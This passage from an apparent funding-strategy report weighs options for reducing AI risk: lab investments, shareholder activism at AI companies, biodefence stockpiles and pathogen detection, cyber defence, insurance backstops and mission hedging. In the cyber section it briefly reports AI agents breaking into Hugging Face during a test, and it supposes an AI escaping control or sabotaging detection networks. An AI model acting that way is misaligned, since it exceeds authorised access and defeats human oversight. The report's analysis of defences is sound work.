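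Critics reply that displaced investors can back a different AI company, which gives the field another well-funded competitor. Safety-minded backers also make a lab more respectable, which helps it recruit researchers who would have refused to work for a more reckless one. The lab's priorities may also change. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, but Zvi reads Anthropic's 2026 prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

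Tallinn's defenders can point to the large safety research team at the frontier that his early money made possible, and to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 when other companies fought parts of it. Whether the investment reduced the risk depends on what the other leading labs would have done without Anthropic. It probably did if OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast, but it might not have if competition from Anthropic brought their models forward by even a few months. The investors' enormous profits don't show whether it reduced the risk, though they provide more money for grants.

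In the example of the invented lab, the harm from added competition could easily outweigh the benefit of the board seat. Suppose another frontier lab would raise existential risk by 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points) by making the race more intense, and the fund's $500 million lifts this lab's chance of reaching the frontier from 5% to 6%. The added competition then raises the risk by 0.1 basis points on average, while the board seat lowers it by only 0.06, so the investment slightly increases the risk overall. If other investors would have supplied all the money anyway, the fund's investment adds no competition, and the seat still lowers the risk by 0.05 basis points.

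A lab with plenty of other offers has little reason to give the fund a board seat. The fund has the most bargaining power when the lab can't get the money elsewhere, but that is also when its money speeds the lab up most. A good deal would need a lab that is already fully funded and still wants a safety-minded investor on its board. Some founders might want one because the fund's name would help them hire, but the fund would then have to count that help as part of the deal's harm.

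## Shareholder activism at listed companies

Anyone can buy shares in a listed company and use the rights that come with them, without negotiating a deal as an early investor must. Shareholder activists use those rights to press the company to behave differently. The fund could pay for this work through a charity without using up its lobbying allowance.

### The activist's tools

Private talks require little more than staff time. An investor writes to the company, asks for a meeting and proposes a change. Small investors usually need allies or the threat of a public vote before a company will listen to them. According to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026), Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, got Microsoft to promise in September 2026 that for another year it would keep its current rules on who may file resolutions,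 whatever regulators decide.

A shareholder resolution is a short request that the company prints on the ballot for its annual meeting. Filing one with a lawyer's help might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nearly all resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that wins a majority.

Activists can also campaign against directors who are up for re-election. After Microsoft left his resolution calling for an independent chair off its ballot in 2025, the investor John Chevedden urged shareholders to vote against Sandra Peterson, who chaired the board's governance committee (Grogan-Fenn, 2025, *Shareholder Setback*). A resolution to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive is on Microsoft's ballot for December 8, 2026.

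In a contest for board seats, activists nominate their own candidates and campaign for them, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. Since 2022 both sides' candidates have had to appear on the same voting card, so shareholders can vote for some from each side. The activists must send their case to the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

Lawsuits vary most in cost. New York pension funds sued AT&T in 2026 for leaving out a resolution on workforce diversity, and AT&T soon agreed to print it. A suit claiming that directors ignored a known danger can take years and cost millions. Companies can also sue investors, as ExxonMobil did in 2024 when it sued two of them over a climate resolution and continued the case after they withdrew the resolution.

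### The rules for filing a resolution

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulation on shareholder resolutions, lets an investor file one resolution per meeting after owning $25,000 of a company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Before the SEC tightened the rule in 2020, $2,000 for one year was enough. Someone who bought about 300 Anthropic shares at the listing could file in late 2027, for the 2028 annual meeting, if the rule still exists.

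A company can leave out a repeat resolution if its most recent vote was below 5% after one attempt in the past five years, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. Companies may also exclude resolutions about "ordinary business", such as the choice of suppliers. In February 2025 SEC staff widened that exclusion by judging a social issue by its importance to the particular company rather than to society.

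Until recently, a company that wanted to omit a shareholder resolution asked SEC staff for a letter agreeing not to object, and the company and the resolution's sponsors usually accepted the answer. On November 17, 2025, the SEC stopped judging most of these requests and began issuing the letters to any company that claimed a reasonable basis for the exclusion. On August 14, 2026, its staff stopped responding to the requests altogether, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026).

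Companies did not start excluding resolutions in large numbers. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts 627 resolutions in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than the year before, of which 63.5% reached a vote, up from 60%. However, resolutions on social issues fell by a third, perhaps because investors expected companies to exclude them. Investors brought six lawsuits over exclusions. Three were settled, two ended largely in the companies' favor, and in the sixth a court ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to include the resolution in its proxy materials.

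On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and company bylaws. The change would also make it easier for companies to cast other shareholders' votes against a resolution that isn't on the ballot. Shareholders who return the company's proxy card would have to tick a box to prevent this (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation*, 2026). A&O Shearman expects no final decision in time to affect the 2027 proxy season.

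A shareholder resolution's place on the ballot matters a great deal. At the 2025 meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company, a shareholder presented a resolution about AI apps on Android phones. The resolution was not in the company's voting materials, and it got 342 votes, with 12.5 billion against, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025).

If the rule is eliminated, rich activists will have an advantage over poor ones. Texas already lets listed companies based there require shareholders to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares before filing a resolution. The fund could easily afford $1 million and the cost of sending its own materials to shareholders, but many of the religious orders and small investors who file resolutions now could not.

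### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best-known victory for activists on a social issue came in May 2021, when Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board. The fund had about $250 million in assets and owned 0.02% of the oil company, a stake worth $40 million to $50 million. According to a column on Nordot, no activist hedge fund had won such a vote with a stake below 0.6% since at least 2013.

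Engine No. 1 expected to spend about $30 million on its campaign at ExxonMobil, more than half the value of its stake. ExxonMobil estimated its own extra costs at about $35 million. The share price would have had to rise by at least 60% to cover Engine No. 1's spending. An investor who cared only about the return on those shares would therefore have had little reason to spend so much, but a philanthropic fund doesn't need to earn the money back.

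Engine No. 1 won by persuading much larger shareholders. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, whose index funds hold shares in nearly every big company, together owned a fifth of ExxonMobil. Shareholder Forum's *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge* (2021) reports that winning them over was the core of the strategy. BlackRock backed three of the four nominees and Vanguard backed two. Big public pension funds in California and New York also supported the campaign, as did Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Engine No. 1 needed this support because small private investors, who usually side with management, reportedly owned 40% of the company.

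These shareholders were already unhappy with ExxonMobil. BlackRock and Vanguard had supported a climate resolution there in 2017, and several large holders voted against its directors in 2020, as *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021) recounts. The company had also earned its shareholders less than its rivals over the previous ten years. Engine No. 1 could therefore argue that ignoring climate change was bad for profits, and it chose nominees with experience in the energy industry. The nominees who won were Gregory Goff, who had run an oil refiner, Kaisa Hietala, a former executive at a renewable fuels company, and Alexander Karsner, a former US energy official.

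The new directors held a quarter of the board but probably changed little. Sharfman (2021), in *The Illusion of Success*, argues that the victory achieved nothing because Engine No. 1 had no real plan for improving the company. Later events mostly support this early verdict. In January 2022 ExxonMobil set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but this excludes the fuel its customers burn, which produces most of the emissions. In 2023 it agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Nobody can know what the old board would have done, and the recovery in oil prices makes the company's later profits a poor measure of the new directors' work.

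A similar campaign would be harder at a large AI company. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that Microsoft's net profit rose by 31% to $133.7 billion in its latest financial year, so its shareholders have little reason to be dissatisfied. Index funds have also become much less willing to support such causes. BlackRock reports that it voted for 47% of environmental and social resolutions in the year to June 2021, but only about 4% in the year to June 2024.

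### How shareholders voted on AI

Most AI resolutions have asked for a report on a present-day problem. None in the table asked a company to limit the development of dangerous models. The last column shows estimated support among outside shareholders.

| Meeting | Request | All votes | Outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% | Roughly half |
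| Amazon, 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% | Slightly higher |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on the sources of AI training data | About 36% | About the same |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Study of how AI-targeted advertising affects human rights | 14.3% | – |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.3% | – |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on discrimination in generative AI | 0.5% | – |
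| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data operations in places with human rights abuses | 27.5% | About the same |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on how well it prevents customers from misusing AI and cloud services | 26.3% | About the same |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 13.4% | About the same |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | About the same |
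| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on misinformation from AI | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on gaps in its handling of users' and cloud customers' data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

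The figures for Alphabet's outside shareholders come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which assumes that all the shares that carry ten votes each, nearly all of them owned by insiders, were voted against every resolution.

Even prominent supporters may bring in few votes. More than 40 investors, who together manage $1.15 trillion, backed the 2026 resolution on Alphabet's handling of data because they wanted to know whether governments could use its technology for surveillance or targeting. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also supported the resolution, which got 6% of the vote. The investors hadn't expected to win, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026).

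The AI resolution with the most support at Alphabet in 2026 came from Chesser's conservative group, ahead of those from a church pension fund and other investors with social aims. A safety resolution could therefore appeal to both political sides. But the conservative group's resolution won only 12.2% of the vote, which is too low after two attempts, so Alphabet can leave it off the next ballot.

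On December 8, Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on misuse of its AI and cloud services. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), this year's filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, almost four times as much as last year's filers did.

### Why founders with most of the votes can't lose

Suppose the founders hold a fraction f of the votes and oppose a resolution. If a fraction s of the other votes supports it, total support is

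s × (1 − f)

If the founders oppose a resolution and hold a fraction f of the votes, activists need more than 0.5/(1 − f) of the other votes to win a majority. That is about 56% if the founders hold 10%, and 83% if they hold 40%. If the founders hold half or more, activists can't win even with all the other votes.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of its votes because their shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one or none. All the ten-vote shares together have 58.9% of the votes, and they make up more of the votes cast because some outside shareholders don't vote. If every ten-vote share was voted at the 2026 meeting, they made up about 68% of the votes cast, which left 32% for outside shareholders. A resolution to give every share one vote failed with 31.1%, or an estimated 96% of the outside votes.

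The minimums for repeat resolutions are harder to reach for the same reason. A third attempt at Alphabet requires 15% support in the previous vote, which takes about 46% of the outside votes. A fourth requires 25%, or about 77% of the outside votes.

Anthropic's seven founders each have 1.6% of the votes through personal shares, according to Financial Express. Their special share adds 50.1%, for a total of 61.3%. If the founders vote together, all other shareholders combined can cast at most 38.7% of the votes against them, even for the minority of board seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't fill.

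| Company | Who has the votes | Could outside shareholders win a contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No dominant holder | Yes |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos has under 10% | Yes |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang has under 4% | Yes |
| Oracle | Larry Ellison has about 40% | Only with about five-sixths of the other votes |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin have 52.7% | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% | No |
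| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk has control | No |
| Anthropic | The founders have 61.3% | Not unless the founders split |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | No |

Activists can win board seats at companies that supply the labs with chips, data centres and money, but not at most of the companies that train the best models. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, but they influence frontier AI mainly through their dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. To influence OpenAI, a new director at Microsoft would have to change how Microsoft used its contracts with OpenAI, and OpenAI would then have to respond.

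A failed shareholder proposal can still embarrass a founder, but the founder can put up with that for a long time. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Safety advocates trying to prevent extinction can't rely on a settlement that comes years later.

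### Does activism change what companies do?

Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 attempts by one large investor to influence 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The attempts were mostly private, and about 18% succeeded. Over the following year, shares in the companies that agreed did about 7 percentage points better than expected, while shares in those that refused showed no clear change. Companies probably accepted the requests that suited them, so this doesn't prove that activism caused the gain.

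Index funds have achieved more when they asked for something simple. In 2017 the three largest began pressing companies to appoint more women to their boards. Todd Gormley and colleagues estimate that the campaigns led American companies to add at least 2.5 times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016. Compliance was easy to check and cost companies almost nothing, whereas delaying a profitable AI model until outsiders have tested it would cost far more.

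Activism for profit can also change a company's conduct as a side effect. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that chemical emissions at a company's plants fell by 17% after a hedge fund targeted it, mainly because the plants produced less. At an AI company, such activism could instead increase risk, since an investor who wants higher profits may push for faster releases.

Studies conflict on whether shareholder resolutions about social issues improve companies' social performance. Jody Grewal, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon found that companies improved on the issue a resolution raised, even though the resolutions hardly ever won a majority. But an earlier study by Parthiban David, Matt Bloom and Amy Hillman found that social performance got worse after companies received resolutions, perhaps because managers put their effort into resisting activists. Both studies used ratings of social performance,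 and a company's rating can rise when it publishes a new policy without changing much else.

### What the fund could get for its money

The strongest argument for activism is that it is cheap. A holder of $25,000 in shares can make a trillion-dollar company put a proposal to a shareholder vote and explain its reasons if the board opposes it. If each attempt costs $200,000 and 18% succeed, the rate in the study by Dimson and his colleagues, each success costs about $1.1 million. Sempere's median estimate for technical research is $27 million per basis point of existential risk reduced, so a success would have to lower that risk by about four in a million to be as cost-effective. A binding promise to let outsiders test every new model might do that, but a general report on AI oversight almost certainly wouldn't.

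Disclosure can be useful even when the company changes nothing else. A published account of failed safety tests would help legislators write rules and give courts evidence that directors knew of a danger. But managers can describe their safeguards at length and keep developing AI at the same speed. Alphabet opposed the 2026 resolution on its audit committee partly by citing its risk and compliance committee, which it set up in October 2025 and which met once that year.

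The main obstacle at companies without a controlling founder is that index funds hold many of the votes, and activists have to persuade them that a request is good for investors. There is a financial argument for AI safety, because an index fund owns shares in almost everything and would lose all of it in a catastrophe. It should therefore accept lower profits at one AI company to protect the rest. But the people who cast its votes can defend supporting a request about lawsuits or lost customers much more easily than one about human extinction. A fund working to reduce AI risk could pay for research that estimates what an AI disaster would cost a typical pension fund, and present the results to the people who vote pension funds' shares.

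Contests for board seats are currently much worse value. In the earlier example, a seat at a frontier lab lowered existential risk by one basis point. If a seat at Microsoft would lower it by a tenth as much, and a $30 million campaign has a one in five chance of winning the seat, the cost is $1.5 billion per basis point. A serious accident could raise the chance of winning to one in two, which would cut the cost to $600 million. Since an activist can't find good candidates in a few weeks, the fund could pay a small team to recruit them in advance and start a campaign only if an accident turned large shareholders against the board.

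For now, $3 million a year would pay for about 15 attempts at $200,000 each. The fund should concentrate them on Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia and ask for changes that outsiders can check. For example, it could ask the boards of Microsoft and Amazon to publish the safety conditions in their contracts with AI labs, and to refuse computing power for any new frontier model that independent testers haven't examined.

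## Defences against AI-enabled attacks

Some defences against AI-enabled attacks work even if no AI lab adopts a safeguard, and many of them don't need a new law either. A respirator protects its wearer from an engineered virus, and a water plant that has repaired its software is harder for any attacker to break into.

Defences against AI-enabled attacks help most against misuse, such as the release of a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. They do little against a seizure of power, because a group that controls a government also controls its stockpiles. They help against loss of control only if the AI relies on attacks that people already know how to resist. Biological defence matters more than cyber defence for reducing existential risk, because a pathogen could kill nearly everyone, while a society has a fair chance of rebuilding after its power grid fails.

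### Masks

The forum post *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* suggests buying protective equipment for everyone in the United States. Giving 350 million people three masks each, at $3 a mask, would cost about $3.2 billion. Masks at that price are probably disposable, so a person using one a day would run out after three days.

Disposable N95s, the close-fitting masks common in hospitals, might also be too weak. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis in which they would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu.

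*The Four Pillars*, a plan from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who has led biosecurity work at Coefficient Giving, favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubbery masks with replaceable filters. Each typically blocks at least 99% of particles. If two people wear masks that filter air in both directions, the amount of virus passing between them falls by a factor of 10,000. Older models don't filter the air people breathe out, so the fund would have to buy newer ones. The plan would give the masks to the people who must leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running, perhaps 12 to 45 million Americans, while everyone else stays indoors.

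*The Four Pillars* estimates that 30 million respirators would cost less than $500 million, or under $17 each, although its price comparison starts at $20. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed that the American government start with 200,000 for about $10 million, or about $50 each. At that price, 30 million would cost three times the estimate in *The Four Pillars*.

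| Purchase | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three disposable masks for every American | $3 | $3.2bn |
| 30 million respirators, lowest estimate | Under $17 | Under $0.5bn |
| 30 million respirators | $50 | $1.5bn |
| 50 million respirators | $50 | $2.5bn |

The fund could equip all of America's roughly 50 million essential workers for less than it would cost to give everyone disposable masks for three days.

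A reusable respirator's facepiece often lasts ten years in storage and its filters last five, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. The Federation puts the long-run cost at about $3 per worker a year, or $150 million a year for 50 million people. A stock of reusable respirators takes up about 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent stock of N95s.

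Distribution is harder. *The Four Pillars* calls for workers to have their respirators within 24 hours, which would be hard to do from a few central warehouses. The Federation proposes keeping one at the workplace for each worker, since a respirator takes up only about as much room as a large coffee mug. But American employers who hand out respirators must normally run a full safety programme, often with medical checks, and a donor can't waive that rule or force companies to store them. The fund could give respirators to utilities and hospitals that agree to store them and hold a yearly drill.

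*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) finds that physical defences against three extreme outbreaks are plausible, assuming that officials act quickly and the public widely complies. Respirators would do less against mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that human immune systems might fail to recognise. These bacteria could spread through soil and dust, so other people's masks would no longer help protect workers. For such an outbreak, the paper recommends only building and testing prototype shelters with filtered air.

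### Detecting an outbreak early

A virus that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill could infect most workers before they know to put on their respirators. Ordinary tests look for known germs, so an attacker can evade them by using a different one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, so it can reveal a previously unknown germ.

The OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio, a non-profit that runs such a system, $17.2 million to cut the time from sample to warning from 14 days to three. If infections double every three days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when the outbreak is about 13 times smaller. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains that most of the gain will come from faster transport, automation and data processing rather than new research. Its laboratory can already handle more than 80 samples a week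 but has run well below that because supplies are expensive. More money would buy more detection immediately, which is rare among the uses in this comparison.

National coverage needs much more sequencing. Patel and colleagues recommend sequencing 145 billion short reads of genetic material a day from wastewater at ten international airports, plus daily swabs from 10,000 volunteers. SecureBio aims for 80 billion pairs of reads a week, or about 16% of the wastewater target, counting each pair as two reads. *The Four Pillars* estimates that a robust early programme would cost under $100 million a year. The method has worked in pilots, but nobody has yet shown that it can catch a stealthy engineered virus in time for governments to act.

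### Screening DNA orders and cleaning the air

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. Many do, but their checks have large gaps. In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The following year, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

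Screening of DNA orders is cheap to improve. SecureDNA already offers its software free, and a team of 50 could update the lists, place test orders and help small suppliers install the software for $20 million a year, assuming $400,000 per person. The experiments show that better screening stops more orders, but they don't show how many attackers it would stop, because an attacker can go to the least careful supplier or make DNA on a benchtop machine. A law that covers every supplier would help more than further improvements at suppliers that are already careful.

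The evidence for germicidal light is weaker. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air but barely penetrates human skin, and in room-sized chambers it removes most airborne bacteria within minutes. But a randomised trial of more conventional germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear drop in respiratory infections on its main measure. If an installed far-UVC lamp costs $1,000 and protects ten workers, covering 50 million workers would cost $5 billion, half of the fund.

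Trials should come before any purchase on that scale. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* points out that no federal research programme in America is responsible for far-UVC or air filtration. Some private money is now coming from Intercept, a $500 million fund against respiratory infections whose backers include Stripe, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Respiratory Therapy. *The Four Pillars* suggests a cheaper project, a tested guide to turning an ordinary building into a clean space within two weeks, using materials such as household insulation and furnace fans. That research would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

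### Cyber defence

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and other poorly funded organisations defend themselves. The money pays for subsidised access to Daybreak, its AI service for finding and fixing security flaws, and for training and technical support. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a target of using up the commitment within six months, starting in the United States.

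The $1 billion that OpenAI is putting behind Daybreak is credit for its own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Credits cost OpenAI less than their face value if running the model costs less than the list price, and unused credits cost it nothing. They also bring in customers who may later pay full price. OpenAI separately offers verified government bodies its standard defensive tier at half price, but charges them the normal rate for its specialised cyber models.

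Credits are still useful to utilities that have people to act on the results, but many don't. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) says these organisations have long lacked staff and time as well as money. An AI model can find a hundred flaws in a pump's control software overnight, but someone has to install the fixes without cutting off the water. A utility needs cash, not credits, to hire that person or replace a controller that is too old to repair. At an assumed $250,000 each, 1,000 security engineers would cost $250 million a year, and each could look after about 50 of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems.

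The fund could also support shared services such as the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends warnings and emergency help to thousands of public bodies. OpenAI is running a training pilot with the centre. The federal government stopped funding the centre in 2025, so a grant would replace lost funding.

There is little evidence that cyber defence prevents disasters. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and help. It reports that teams fixed flaws without interrupting the water supply, but it published no count of attacks prevented. Unlike masks, cyber defence also applies to AI systems that escape control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. Better security limits what such agents can do, at least while they are no more capable than they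 were that summer.

### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation gives cash grants through its AI resilience programme, which covers biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme. In mid-2026, he reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, and that the Foundation now sees alignment as only one part of the task.

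The fund could work with the OpenAI Foundation's programme, but the programme is also a reason to spend less. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expects the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over a year across all its programmes. If the Foundation is about to pay for national pathogen detection, the fund's $100 million would add little. But some recipients need a donor with no tie to an AI company. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, so it had to separate the testing team's leadership and budget from the work the Foundation pays for.

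### Promising to buy a better product

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product, or to top up its price, if someone makes one that meets a set standard. The seller knows a market will exist, and the buyer pays nothing if every attempt fails.

The best-known case is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and kills many young children. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their doses, and in return agreed to keep supplying poor countries at no more than $3.50. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that the vaccines had reached 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives.

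Some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway. An earlier version of the vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and the first two vaccines to qualify were already in late development when the donors made their commitment. The commitment is therefore better evidence that a guaranteed market leads companies to build factories than that it leads them to invent new products.

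Respirators suit an advance market commitment because laboratories can measure how well they filter and fit. The fund could promise an extra $15 on each of the first 30 million respirators that need no individual fitting, last ten years and sell for $10 or less. This would cost at most $450 million, and the money could stay invested until a manufacturer succeeded. The fund would have to set the money aside under a contract it couldn't cancel, or companies wouldn't build the factories. Far-UVC light is a poor candidate because nobody can yet write a standard that guarantees fewer infections.

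### Backing insurers

Pathways AI suggests that a large donor could act as a reinsurer, a company that insures insurance companies. Many insurers don't yet offer AI-specific cover, partly because one attack could hit thousands of customers at once. The donor would promise to pay losses above a certain level, which would let insurers sell policies to hospitals, utilities and local governments.

The fund might help insurers cover losses from AI disasters, as governments already do for terrorism. Since 2002, the American government has promised to pay most of the insured losses from a large terrorist attack once an insurer has paid its own share. The fund might cover losses between $200 million and $1.2 billion, a maximum payout of $1 billion. If there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that requires the full payout, the expected cost is $20 million a year, before counting any premiums the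 fund collects. The fund should keep the money for this in government bonds rather than AI shares, which could crash after the same disaster.

Insurance payouts can't reverse an extinction, so the backstop would lower existential risk only if insurers refused cover to customers without tested backups and manual controls. American fire insurers once played a similar role by paying for the safety testing of electrical goods. Cheap cover without such conditions would encourage carelessness. The fund shouldn't backstop cover for frontier labs at all.

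### Should the fund pay for this?

These defences can absorb a lot of money without needing many people with scarce skills. A procurement team can buy $2.5 billion of respirators, whereas granting the same sum to research groups in one year would take about 50 grant investigators working at the rate of Coefficient Giving's technical team. Founding new defence organisations is slower, because Pathways AI expects a shortage of founders in this area too. These defences also carry little risk of harm, since unneeded respirators can stay in storage. Software that finds security flaws is an exception, because attackers can use it as well.

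The main argument against the fund buying respirators is that protecting the population is a government's job. If the American government would have bought the same stock five years later, and the stock lasts ten years, the fund's purchase adds only five years of protection. Persuading the government to buy respirators could also be far cheaper. Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* describes grants with this aim. If a $5 million campaign raised the chance of a $2.5 billion government purchase by two percentage points, it would yield an expected $50 million of respirators.

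Governments have a poor record of maintaining stockpiles. In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, enough to give 50 million workers one a day for just under 11 days, and many states have begun discarding the masks they bought in 2020. The fund could start by buying one million respirators at $50 each and placing them in utilities that agree to publish what storage and drills cost. It could then use the results to press for public money, and should buy the rest itself only if governments still refuse to pay.

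Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a 1–3% chance that a biological disaster will wipe out humanity in the lifetimes of people alive today. Suppose that one percentage point of this risk falls in the ten years a stockpile lasts. Fifty million respirators and ten years of detection and DNA screening would cost about $3.7 billion. If these measures cut the risk by a tenth, each basis point of risk reduction would cost $370 million, far more than Sempere's median of $27 million for technical research but well below his upper limit of about $3 billion. If they cut it by half, each basis point would cost $74 million. Protecting one country's essential workers might be enough to prevent extinction, though it would leave billions of people elsewhere exposed.

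These defences would do little against a superhuman AI that wanted people dead. *The Four Pillars* argues that every pathogen must physically enter the body, however clever its designer, which does limit any attacker. But such an AI could release several pathogens at once, sabotage the detection network or use a weapon that masks don't stop. If a donor puts the total risk at 10%, with eight percentage points from loss of control and one from engineered pandemics, halving the pandemic risk would still leave a total of 9.5%.

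## Holding AI shares as a hedge

The fund will have to invest whatever it doesn't spend immediately. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem worsens, so that the fund has more money when it is most needed. For AI risk, the obvious assets are shares in AI companies and their suppliers. If AI advances faster than people expect, these companies will probably earn more, and the danger will probably be closer.

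Anyone with a global index fund already owns some AI shares, so hedging means owning more of them than an ordinary investor would. *A preliminary model of mission correlated investing* gives an example from climate change, in which an ordinary investor might have 10% of a portfolio in the oil company ExxonMobil and a donor who hedges might have 19%.

### From tobacco to AI

Some charities refuse to own shares in companies whose business they oppose, and others ignore the conflict and invest for profit. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed that a foundation fighting lung cancer could instead buy extra tobacco shares. The shares would gain value if smoking increased, so the foundation could pay for more anti-smoking campaigns, and they would lose value if smoking declined, when the foundation would need less money.

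In the 2017 version of the paper, Roth Tran works out how a foundation gains or loses by moving a little money from one asset, k, to another, j. Two parts of the answer are familiar to any investor: the difference in expected return and the difference in exposure to the whole market. Mission hedging adds a third part,

Cov(U_A, ε_j − ε_k)

where U_A is the good that another dollar would do and ε is the part of an asset's return that is specific to the company. Ordinary investors try to get rid of company-specific risk by diversifying. A foundation may want more of it if the company tends to do well when the foundation's money does the most good.

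Hedging makes sense only if each dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran describes two ways this can happen. The harm may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or spending may work in proportion to the problem. For example, a campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations", those with one definite cause.

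Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to AI in a forum post about investing in "evil" companies to do more good, though his worked example was about climate change. A $1 million endowment in fossil fuel shares earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while a diversified one earns $50,000 either way. If donations do ten times as much good when warming is severe, and both outcomes are equally likely, then on average the fossil fuel endowment earns $15,000 less but its donations do 11% more good.

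That result depends on the tenfold difference, which Hillebrandt chose for illustration. It also depends on knowing which way the shares will move when money becomes more useful. Tobacco profits follow smoking fairly closely, but the link between AI companies' profits and the value of safety spending is much less certain.

### A two-state example

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a $10 billion fund would grow to $14 billion in either case if it diversified. Suppose also that if it bought only AI shares, it would have $20 billion after fast progress and $6 billion after slow progress. AI shares would then leave the fund with less on average, at $13 billion.

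Let a dollar do w times as much good in the fast state as in the slow one. AI shares then do more good on average if

2w + 0.6 > 1.4w + 1.4

which simplifies to w > 4/3. The table shows the average good done per dollar invested, counting a dollar spent in the slow state as 1.

| Value of a dollar in the fast state (w) | Diversified portfolio | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
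| 4/3 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 4.30 |

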